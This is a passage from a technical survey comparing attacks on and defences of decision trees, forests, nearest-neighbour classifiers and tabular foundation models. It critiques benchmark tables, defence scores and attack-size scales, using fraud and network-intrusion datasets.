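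Vos and Verwer (2022) also proposed robust relabelling, which makes a trained tree more robust by changing only the labels of its leaves. Two training points with different labels conflict if an attacker could move both to the same leaf, because that leaf can have only one label. The best relabelling is found by discarding the fewest points needed to remove every conflict. With two classes, this is the same vertex-cover problem as in adversarial pruning, so a matching algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

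In the tree above, the legitimate payment at (4.9, 8) can reach the same leaf as each of the four frauds. Accepting an error on this one payment removes every conflict. The new leaf for amounts of at most 5 then gets the label "fraudulent", and adversarial accuracy returns to 7/8. But relabelling cannot fix badly placed thresholds. If the tree has only the amount split, its best relabelling is a constant classifier, with an adversarial accuracy of 4/8.

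### Ensembles of stumps

A stump is a tree with a single split. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) showed how to calculate exactly, during training, the worst ℓ∞ attack on an ensemble of boosted stumps. Each stump tests only one feature, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature independently, so the algorithm groups the stumps by feature, finds the worst value for each group, and adds up the results.

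Suppose a fraudulent payment is at (5, 5) and the attacker can change each feature by up to 1. A positive sum means "fraudulent", and there are three stumps:

- The first outputs +0.6 for amounts above 4.5 and −0.2 otherwise.
- The second outputs −0.4 for amounts above 5.5 and +0.3 otherwise.
- The third outputs +0.5 for frequencies above 4.2 and +0.1 otherwise.

Lowering the amount to 4.5 reduces the combined output of the two amount stumps to 0.1, the lowest they can reach. The lowest output for frequency is also 0.1, so the ensemble still outputs +0.2 under the worst attack. The quick bound described earlier, which adds the lowest reachable leaf value of each tree, would give only −0.5.

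Training then minimises the loss under this worst attack. Deeper trees test several features, so they can't be grouped by feature. For these trees, Andriushchenko and Hein use the quick bound, so training minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack. According to Gerlach and colleagues, this increases computation over standard boosting by a factor of the order of log T · log n, for T trees and n training points.

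Horváth and colleagues (2022) use stumps for a different kind of certificate, called smoothing. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input and outputs the label the ensemble gives most often. A small change to the input only slightly changes the distribution of noisy inputs, so a label with a large enough majority cannot change. For most classifiers, estimating this majority requires many random samples. With stumps and independent noise on each feature, the outputs for different features are independent, so an algorithm can compute the majority without sampling by combining their distributions one feature at a time.

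For example, suppose a single stump labels payments above 5 fraudulent, and the classifier adds uniform noise between −1 and 1 to the amount. A payment of 4.2 becomes a value between 3.2 and 5.2, so it is labelled "legitimate" with a probability of 90%. Each change of 0.1 in the amount can reduce this probability by at most five percentage points. "Legitimate" therefore remains the more likely label for any change smaller than 0.8, which is the exact distance to the threshold. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, because the original ensemble may give a different label even for the unaltered input.

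### Training time and adversarial accuracy

Gerlach and colleagues compared ordinary forests and boosted trees with several robust methods on six datasets. They tuned each method's settings, including the attack budget used in training, for both accuracy and adversarial accuracy. Test attack budgets ranged from 0.00015 on the card-fraud data to 0.06 on the German credit data. The table shows median adversarial accuracy over seven runs and the range of median training times across the datasets.

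| Dataset | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Robust-splitting forest | TREANT forest | Robust boosting (Andriushchenko and Hein) | Robust-splitting boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Malware | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.57 | – | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Ionosphere | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| German credit | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
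| Card fraud | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.73 | – | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Adult | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 | – | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Training time | 0.04–0.6 s | 0.4–3 s | 0.2–4 s | 539–2,905 s | 11–2,823 s | 0.2–14 s |

GROOT forests and robust-splitting forests had the best adversarial accuracy for their training time. Robust boosting had or tied for the highest adversarial accuracy on four datasets, but it never beat the better of these two forests by more than 0.02. On the card-fraud data, it took 47 minutes to train, compared with 2.5 seconds for GROOT. TREANT did not finish on the three largest datasets within the 48-hour limit, which included tuning and verification.

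The training times cover only the final model. Tuning requires training and verifying many models, so a method that trains quickly can still be slow overall if its forests take long to verify.

Robust training made a large difference only on the malware and card-fraud data, and a smaller one on ionosphere. On wine, German credit and Adult, an ordinary forest with settings tuned for robustness did about as well. No method scored much above 0.70 on German credit, which is about what a constant classifier would score, because 70% of the applicants have the same label.

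On card fraud, the attack reduced an ordinary forest's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.10 in this comparison, which is puzzling because Gerlach and colleagues had chosen the attack budget to reduce it by about a tenth. The benefit of robust training on this dataset may therefore be much smaller for a forest with other settings. Gerlach and colleagues also could not explain why robust splitting helped boosted trees so little, when it had clearly helped in the original experiments.

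Adding random noise to the training data was less reliable than robust splitting. The noise raised the adversarial accuracy of forests from 0.83 to 0.88 on the ionosphere dataset but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.50 on the German credit dataset.

### Switching between equally accurate trees

Many trees can be almost equally accurate on the same data. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training objective is within a small tolerance of the best, typically a loss of 1% to 3% in accuracy. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study of small decision trees found trees in this set that were as robust as trees trained for robustness. If this holds more widely, a defender could train for accuracy alone and select a robust tree from the set.

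Their own proposal, which they call reactive robustness, is to switch trees after an attack. For this to work, the two trees must differ enough that adversarial examples made for one fail to fool the other. If the attack causes the first tree to misclassify 60% of inputs, and the second tree disagrees with it on only 10% of the altered inputs, the second tree must misclassify at least 50%.

They tested this by generating adversarial examples for the most accurate tree and running the other trees in the set on them. The attack had less effect on trees whose predictions on the original data differed more from those of the most accurate tree. But this measures how well the attack transfers, which is a weaker test than adversarial accuracy because a white-box attacker could attack the replacement tree directly.

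An attacker could also look for an input that fools several trees at once. Hsu and colleagues argue that finding such an input takes a lot of computation and that none may exist, and they report that switching can still work against such attacks. The computation argument is weak for small trees, since exact attacks already handle ensembles of hundreds of larger ones. The argument that no such input may exist is stronger, because trees that rely on different features may have no common adversarial example within the attacker's budget.

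Keeping many trees available also creates a privacy risk if outsiders can see them. Hsu and colleagues trained sets of trees on 100 data points and tried to reconstruct those points from up to 200 of the trees. The reconstruction was more accurate when the trees differed more. Variety helps a defender switch trees but also reveals more of the training data, so Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping a varied set internally and disclosing only a limited number of its trees.

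## How attacks and defences compare across classifiers

The comparisons of robust tree learners in the previous section leave out nearest neighbours. Yang and colleagues tested the same attack and the same defence on nearest neighbours, single trees and random forests. Their results compare a general method with methods made for one classifier.

### The 2020 experiment

The experiments used nine two-class datasets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Three contain images of clothing or digits, reduced to 25 features, and the others have between 2 and 54 features. Trees had a depth of at most 5, and each forest had 100 trees.

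Their measure of an attack A on a classifier f is empirical robustness, the average size of the changes that A needs:

ER(A, f) = average of ‖x − x_A‖∞ over 100 test inputs x that f classifies correctly,

where x_A is the adversarial example that A finds for x. A lower value means a stronger attack. If the attack is exact, ER is the average robustness radius of these inputs. Otherwise it is an upper bound on that average.

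Their measure of a defence is the defence score, which divides the empirical robustness of the defended classifier f_D by that of the undefended one:

defence score = ER(A, f_D) / ER(A, f).

For example, the exact attack on 1-NN needed an average change of 0.151 on the Australian dataset before pruning and 0.249 afterwards, so the defence score is 1.65. A score below 1 means the defence made the classifier easier to fool.

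UCSD ML describes the score differently, as the average of each input's ratio. This can give a very different number. If a defence raises one input's radius from 0.01 to 0.10 and another's from 0.19 to 0.20, the ratio of the averages is 1.5, but the average of the ratios is about 5.5. The published scores match the ratio of averages.

Each figure is based on 100 test inputs, and Yang and colleagues' instructions for reproducing the figures with their code give only one random seed. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

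### The region-based attack against its rivals

Yang and colleagues compared the region-based attack with the black-box attack by Cheng and colleagues and with attacks made for particular classifiers. These included the direct attack and the smooth substitute for nearest neighbours, and the heuristic by Papernot and colleagues for single trees. The table shows each classifier's empirical robustness under the region-based attack and under the best of the other attacks. The region-based attack is exact for 1-NN and single trees, and approximate for 3-NN and forests.

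| Dataset | 1-NN: rival | 1-NN: region | 3-NN: rival | 3-NN: region | Tree: rival | Tree: region | Forest: rival | Forest: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.391 | 0.278 | 0.139 | 0.070 | 0.364 | 0.446 |
| Breast-cancer | 0.223 | 0.137 | 0.329 | 0.204 | 0.334 | 0.255 | 0.451 | 0.383 |
| Diabetes | 0.074 | 0.035 | 0.130 | 0.078 | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
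| T-shirts and shirts | 0.162 | 0.034 | 0.184 | 0.064 | 0.182 | 0.114 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Fourclass | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.197 | 0.137 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| Half-moon | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.149 |

For 1-NN, 3-NN and single trees, the region-based attack needed the smallest change on all nine datasets. This was guaranteed for 1-NN and trees, where the attack is exact and so finds the smallest possible change. On the two datasets with two features, Fourclass and half-moon, the best rival attack on 1-NN needed a change about a fifth larger than the exact attack did. On the three image datasets, which have 25 features, it needed a change three to five times as large. Relying on the rival attacks alone would therefore greatly overestimate the robustness of 1-NN on the images.

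The 3-NN result is less certain because the approximate region-based attack can return a point that doesn't fool the classifier, unless the program checks each region's predicted label. If the code omits that check, invalid points could account for some of the attack's advantage. GeoAdEx later fooled 3-NN with smaller ℓ2 changes than this attack needed.

On random forests, the region-based attack did better than the black-box attack on only five of the nine datasets, and tied or did worse on the other four, even though it had full access to the forest. This is a weakness of the attack, which searches only 100 of a forest's regions. The exact integer program and the leaf-tuple attack both use knowledge of the trees more efficiently.

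### Pruning, robust splitting and adversarial training

For the defences, Yang and colleagues pruned each dataset once and trained every classifier on what remained. They compared this with adversarial training, with the 2018 defence by Wang and colleagues for 1-NN, and with robust splitting for trees and forests. The table gives the defence scores on six of the datasets:

| Classifier and defence | Australian | Breast-cancer | Diabetes | T-shirts and shirts | Fourclass | Half-moon |
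|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN, adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 1-NN, Wang and colleagues | 1.65 | 1.05 | 4.69 | 2.09 | 3.09 | 1.98 |
| 1-NN, pruning | 1.65 | 1.41 | 4.69 | 2.12 | 3.09 | 2.73 |
| 3-NN, adversarial training | 0.68 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 3-NN, pruning | 1.20 | 1.39 | 2.97 | 1.47 | 3.09 | 1.92 |
| Tree, adversarial training | 2.36 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
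| Tree, robust splitting | 5.86 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 3.91 | 1.23 | 1.98 |
| Tree, pruning | 2.37 | 1.19 | 2.22 | 1.85 | 3.04 | 2.58 |
| Forest, adversarial training | 1.07 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Forest, robust splitting | 1.12 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.92 | 1.01 |
| Forest, pruning | 1.04 | 1.26 | 2.22 | 1.81 | 3.59 | 1.82 |

Pruning scored above 1 for every classifier on every dataset. It beat robust splitting on six of the nine datasets for single trees and on seven for forests. This is surprising because robust splitting was designed for trees, while pruning doesn't control where a tree's thresholds fall. But when robust splitting won on single trees, it sometimes won by a large margin, as on the Australian data.

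Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually makes non-parametric classifiers less robust, but the evidence for this comes mainly from nearest neighbours. The conclusion holds for 1-NN and 3-NN, where adversarial training scored below 1 on eight of the nine datasets for each. It scored below 1 on only three datasets for single trees and at least four for forests, and most of the forest scores were so close to 1 that adversarial training made little difference.

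How the altered copies were made helps to explain the nearest-neighbour scores. Each training point was attacked once, and a strong attack puts the altered copy just across the boundary. Copies from opposite classes then end up on each other's side, which creates new boundaries closer to the original points, as in the earlier example of 1-NN with two stored payments.

An early version of the paper also tested logistic regression and a small neural network, and the defences ranked in the opposite order. Adversarial training scored higher than pruning on all nine datasets for logistic regression and on eight for the network. On the Covtype data, for instance, the network scored 11.50 with adversarial training and 2.94 with pruning. This suggests that pruning suits classifiers that predict from nearby points, and that adversarial training suits models trained by minimising a loss.

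### A setting of 0.3

Pruning seems to have been set weaker than the other two general defences, although Yang and colleagues set all three to 0.3 and describe the settings as matching. In the instructions for their code, 0.3 is a "separation parameter" for pruning but an "attack strength" for adversarial training. The number of points left after pruning also indicates that 0.3 is the whole gap between the classes. Pruning therefore prepared the classifiers for changes of up to 0.15, while adversarial training and robust splitting prepared them for changes of up to 0.3.

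We can't tell which defence this favoured. Training against a larger attack may increase the average radius, and therefore the defence score, but it may also make a tree reject useful splits. Yang and colleagues could not have made the settings equal by raising the gap to 0.6, because on three of the datasets pruning had already removed all or nearly all of one class at a gap of 0.5.

Even an attack of 0.15 is large, as it lets the attacker move every feature by 15% of its range at once. The tests of robust tree learners by Vos and Verwer used 0.1, and those by Gerlach and colleagues used at most 0.06. The appendix also has results for a gap of 0.1, which corresponds to changes of 0.05. These are the medians over the nine datasets, with nearest neighbours trained on at most 2,000 points:

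| Classifier | Median defence score, gap 0.1 | Median change in accuracy, gap 0.1 | Median defence score, gap 0.3 | Median change in accuracy, gap 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 1.04 | 0 | 2.12 | −2.0 points |
| 3-NN | 1.00 | −0.5 points | 1.47 | −2.0 points |
| Single tree | 1.01 | 0 | 2.22 | −4.5 points |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0 | 1.81 | −4.5 points |

At the smaller gap, pruning had almost no effect on a typical dataset because it removed few or no points. It scored slightly below 1 for forests on four of the nine datasets. The large improvements in the main results occurred at the larger gap.

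Half-moon is an exception, and shows how much the results depend on choosing the gap for each dataset. For 1-NN, a gap of 0.1 raised the average radius from 0.059 to 0.151 and lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Increasing the gap to 0.3 raised the radius only to 0.161 and lowered accuracy by another 7.5 points. A defender would prefer the smaller gap here, but Yang and colleagues used 0.3 for every dataset in their main comparison.

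### Accuracy that the defence score ignores

Empirical robustness is averaged over only the test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. The averages for defended and undefended classifiers therefore cover different inputs, and a defence can raise its score by misclassifying inputs that would have lowered the average.

Suppose an undefended classifier is correct on 100 inputs, of which 50 have a radius of 0.02 and 50 a radius of 0.20. A defence then makes the classifier misclassify the first 50 and leaves the other radii unchanged. The average radius over correctly classified inputs rises from 0.11 to 0.20, which gives a defence score of 1.8, although no input has become harder to attack.

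The diabetes data come close to this. At a gap of 0.5, the pruned 3-NN classifier gave every input the same label and was right on 66.0% of test inputs, so that is the accuracy of a constant classifier. The pruned classifiers at a gap of 0.3 did about as well:

| Classifier | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, gap 0.3 | Defence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 69.5% | 66.0% | 4.69 |
| 3-NN | 75.5% | 65.5% | 2.97 |
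| Single tree | 71.5% | 67.0% | 2.22 |
| Random forest | 75.5% | 66.0% | 2.22 |

The score of 4.69 is the highest pruning achieved for 1-NN in these tests. But adversarial accuracy never exceeds ordinary accuracy, so a constant classifier would do at least as well as the pruned 1-NN, 3-NN or forest against attacks of any size on this test set. The tree's advantage over the constant classifier is two of the 200 test inputs.

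A simple correction is to give misclassified inputs a radius of zero. The average radius then equals accuracy times empirical robustness, which is also the area under the curve of adversarial accuracy against attack size. For the random forest on Fourclass, pruning raised empirical robustness from 0.133 to 0.478 but lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 66.5%. The corrected averages are 0.130 before pruning and 0.318 after, which reduces the score from 3.59 to 2.44. For the single tree on half-moon, where pruning lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 67.0%, the correction reduces the score from 2.58 to 1.82.

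With this correction, pruning still scores above 1 for all four classifiers on all nine datasets, so lost accuracy explains only part of the gain. However, even the corrected score favours classifiers that rarely change their output, because a constant classifier has infinite radius wherever it is correct.

Adversarial accuracy at a stated attack size avoids this problem, and Yang and colleagues plotted it against attack size. In one version of the paper, the curves cover all 200 test inputs and so start at each classifier's ordinary accuracy. For trees and forests on the diabetes and T-shirt data, pruning gave higher accuracy than robust splitting at larger attack sizes in three of the four comparisons. On diabetes, however, a classifier that always predicted the majority class would have 66% accuracy at every attack size.

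The doctoral thesis *A Principled Approach to Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yang, 2022) includes the same experiment but draws the appendix curves from only the 100 correctly predicted inputs. Every curve therefore starts at 100%, which hides the accuracy lost to pruning. The curves can show how quickly attacks defeat a classifier on inputs it gets right, but not which classifier is right more often under attack.

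The appendix lists accuracies for the pruned classifiers but not for trees or forests trained with robust splitting, so we can correct only pruning's score for lost accuracy. On single trees, pruning's largest advantages over robust splitting include those on Fourclass and half-moon, where pruning lowered accuracy by 22 and 28 points. If robust splitting lowered accuracy less on these datasets, correcting both scores would narrow the difference.

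### Ratios of upper bounds

The defence scores are ratios of exact radii for 1-NN and single trees. For 3-NN and forests they are ratios of upper bounds, so these scores can be too high or too low. Suppose a defence doubles the true average radius from 0.10 to 0.20. The score would be 1 instead of 2 if the attack overestimated only the first radius, as 0.20, and 4 if it overestimated only the second, as 0.40.

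The forest on the Australian data is a real example, with a score of 1.04 (0.465 divided by 0.446). But the black-box attack had already fooled the undefended forest with an average change of 0.364, so 0.446 is too high. Dividing by 0.364 would give 1.28 if 0.465 were correct for the pruned forest. But 0.465 is also only an upper bound, so the true score could be higher or lower than either 1.04 or 1.28.

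Pruning may also weaken the attack used to evaluate it. The approximate region-based attack picks its regions from the training points closest to the input, and pruning removes points near the other class. If the attack uses the pruned training set, it starts from points farther away and may miss vulnerable regions nearby. This would inflate the scores for pruning with 3-NN and forests, but not the scores for robust splitting, which leaves the training data unchanged.

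Inexact attacks can also understate a defence's benefit. In the earlier test of robust splitting on the digits 2 and 6, the improvement measured with a black-box attack was only about half the true improvement. The comparison between pruning and robust splitting is therefore more reliable for single trees than for forests.

### More training data, higher scores

Yang and colleagues report 1-NN results for two training-set sizes on some of the larger datasets. The defence score went up with more data on each of these three:

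| Dataset | Training points | Average radius, undefended | Average radius, gap 0.3 | Defence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 1,000 | 0.076 | 0.241 | 3.17 |
| Covtype | 2,000 | 0.066 | 0.289 | 4.38 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 2,000 | 0.034 | 0.072 | 2.12 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 12,000 | 0.029 | 0.075 | 2.59 |
| Dresses and sandals | 2,000 | 0.089 | 0.096 | 1.08 |
| Dresses and sandals | 12,000 | 0.075 | 0.089 | 1.19 |

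In every case, the undefended classifier became easier to fool as the training set grew. For dresses and sandals, the pruned classifier did too, but its radius fell by a smaller percentage, so the score still rose. This fits the earlier theory that 1-NN becomes easier to fool with more data where labels are noisy. Pruning removes every differently labelled pair within the chosen gap.

A defence score measured on 2,000 training points may understate how well pruning would work on a larger set. Scores from studies with different training-set sizes also aren't comparable, even if the dataset and the attack are the same.

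In the image results, attack sizes are measured on the 25 derived features, not on pixels. The choice of features also affects which points pruning deletes. Yang and colleagues show deleted 1s and 7s that look like the opposite digit, but they say the deleted clothing images resemble their neighbours in the reduced features.

### Later evidence on pruning

Zhang and colleagues' (2026) earlier experiment on breast-cancer data avoids several of these problems. It measures the error on all test inputs, so misclassifying difficult inputs does not improve a defence's score, and it uses smaller attacks. Pruned k-NN kept a small advantage over Wang and colleagues' 2018 defence but did worse than Zhang and colleagues' own method. The experiment used one small dataset and did not include trees or forests.

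Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri did not compare pruning with another defence in their half-moon experiments, so their results don't show whether a defender should choose pruning over the alternatives.

### Single trees and a small neural network

The undefended classifiers in the 2020 experiment also allow a comparison with a neural network. Yang and colleagues attacked their two-layer network with projected gradient descent. Selected averages are:

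| Dataset | 1-NN, exact | Single tree, exact | Neural network, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.151 | 0.070 | 0.046 |
| Breast-cancer | 0.137 | 0.255 | 0.149 |
| Covtype | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.016 |
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Half-moon | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.115 |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 0.079 | 0.117 | 0.072 |

The tree needed a larger average change than the network on eight of the nine datasets, all but half-moon. The attack on the network is inexact, but a better attack could only lower the network's average, so this result would still hold. The tree also needed larger changes than 1-NN on seven datasets, and the attacks on the tree and 1-NN are both exact.

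Kantchelian and colleagues, by contrast, found their tree ensembles easier to fool than a neural network on the digits 2 and 6. Their boosted model had 1,000 trees, while the trees here had at most 32 leaves. A small tree has few thresholds, so an input tends to lie farther from the nearest one that would change the prediction. The results are compatible, and neither supports a general ranking of trees and neural networks.

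Differences in accuracy also limit the comparison. On Covtype, the network was right on 86.0% of test inputs and the tree on 71.5%. The network's more detailed boundary made it more accurate but ran close to many inputs.

It remains unclear whether forests are harder to fool than single trees. The region-based attack needed a larger average perturbation to fool forests on eight of the nine datasets, but these averages are upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that would work, and the attack searched few of each forest's regions. In tests by Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, the same attack overestimated this smallest perturbation by a factor of about 70 for a boosted model on MNIST.

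### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables, are a newer rival to boosted trees. Given a set of labelled rows, called the context, the model predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Like a nearest-neighbour classifier, it uses the labelled rows themselves at prediction time.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, compared two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, with XGBoost on two network-intrusion datasets, CIC-IDS2017 (75 features) and N-BaIoT (114 features). They first dropped any feature that could separate the classes almost by itself and removed duplicate rows, which made up about 41% of N-BaIoT. They gave each model the same 2,000 labelled rows, half benign and half malicious, and repeated every test five times with 1,000 test rows. All three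 models classified nearly every unaltered row correctly.

For each model, Nassiri and colleagues trained a small neural network as a substitute that imitates the model's output probabilities. They ran 50 steps of projected gradient descent against the substitute, then submitted the altered rows to the real model. The evasion rate is the share of correctly classified rows whose predicted label changes.

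As a control, they added random noise of up to the same size to each feature. The difference between the two rates measures how much the attacker gains by choosing a direction. If an attack flips 60% of rows and noise flips 55%, the model is fragile, but the attack has contributed little. The highest differences they report for each model are:

| Dataset | Model | Evasion rate minus noise rate | Attack size, in standard deviations |
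|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.385 | 0.30 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.380 | 0.20 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL | 0.351 | 0.05 |
| N-BaIoT | XGBoost | 0.520 | 0.10 |
| N-BaIoT | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.543 | 0.30 |
| N-BaIoT | TabICL | 0.514 | 0.50 |

The three models have similar peaks but reach them in opposite orders on the two datasets. XGBoost peaks at a larger attack size than the other two models on CIC-IDS2017 and at a smaller one on N-BaIoT. These results give no evidence that either kind of model is more robust in general.

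The random-noise control also changes how we should read some of the raw rates. On CIC-IDS2017, at an attack size of 0.5, random noise fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did, and the difference between the two rates fell to 0.006. XGBoost was more resistant to noise on N-BaIoT, where noise of that size changed 26.1% of its labels and the attack changed 64.7%.

The attack probably understates XGBoost's weakness, because XGBoost's output jumps at thresholds that a smooth substitute can only approximate. Nassiri and colleagues report that the substitutes agreed with the real models on 98% to 99% of unaltered rows, but two models that are each right on 99% of rows must agree on at least 98%, even if their boundaries differ. Square Attack and the exact integer program search a tree ensemble directly and could well find more adversarial examples. Running the exact attack on XGBoost alone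 would make the comparison unfair to XGBoost, since these tests include no exact attack on the foundation models.

The altered rows may also not correspond to any possible network traffic. The attacker could change each feature independently, and Nassiri and colleagues say that changes of 0.5 standard deviations may be unrealistic for some features.

### Adding rows near the other class

One of their other tests does almost the opposite of adversarial pruning. The attacker may choose some of the 2,000 labelled rows but can't alter their features or labels. For each row xᵢ with label yᵢ, the attacker computes the distance to the closest row with another label,

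dᵢ = min { ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂ : yⱼ ≠ yᵢ },

and fills up to 20% of the set with the rows for which this distance is smallest. Pruning deletes many such rows, so we might expect their presence to do harm.

Accuracy hardly changed. For XGBoost trained on the selected rows, it went from 99.56% to 99.54% on CIC-IDS2017 and from 99.86% to 99.82% on N-BaIoT. It did not fall systematically even on the 10% of test rows closest to the other class. Pruning at small gaps also left accuracy about the same. Nassiri and colleagues did not attack the test rows after biasing the selection, so their result isn't evidence against pruning. Rows near the other class could bring the boundary closer to many inputs without causing any errors on unaltered data.

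Another of their attacks would largely get past pruning. They set a few features of some context rows to 10 standard deviations, labelled those rows benign, and then gave malicious test rows the same values. With only 10 such context rows among 2,000, TabPFN-2.5 labelled 95.9% of the altered malicious rows benign on CIC-IDS2017, and TabICL 99.7%. XGBoost labelled none of them benign, but it had trained on clean data, so its resistance to the attack wasn't tested. The planted context rows lie far from ordinary malicious rows, so pruning would keep most of them unless it required an enormous gap between rows with different labels.

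### Attack sizes on different scales

The 2020 experiment and the tests of foundation models both use an attack size of 0.3, but on different scales. Yang and colleagues scale each feature by its range, so 0.3 is 30% of the distance from the lowest value to the highest. Nassiri and colleagues scale by the standard deviation, as do Rajhans and Khawarev in their tests of ZOO and Square Attack.

For a feature spread evenly over its range, an attack of 0.3 standard deviations is about 9% of the range, while an attack of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 30%. The gap is much larger for a skewed feature. Suppose the number of packets in a connection runs from 0 to 1,000 but has a standard deviation of 10. The first attack changes it by 3 packets and the second by 300. A classifier could therefore resist every attack in one study and none in another that scales features differently, even if it is equally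 robust in both.
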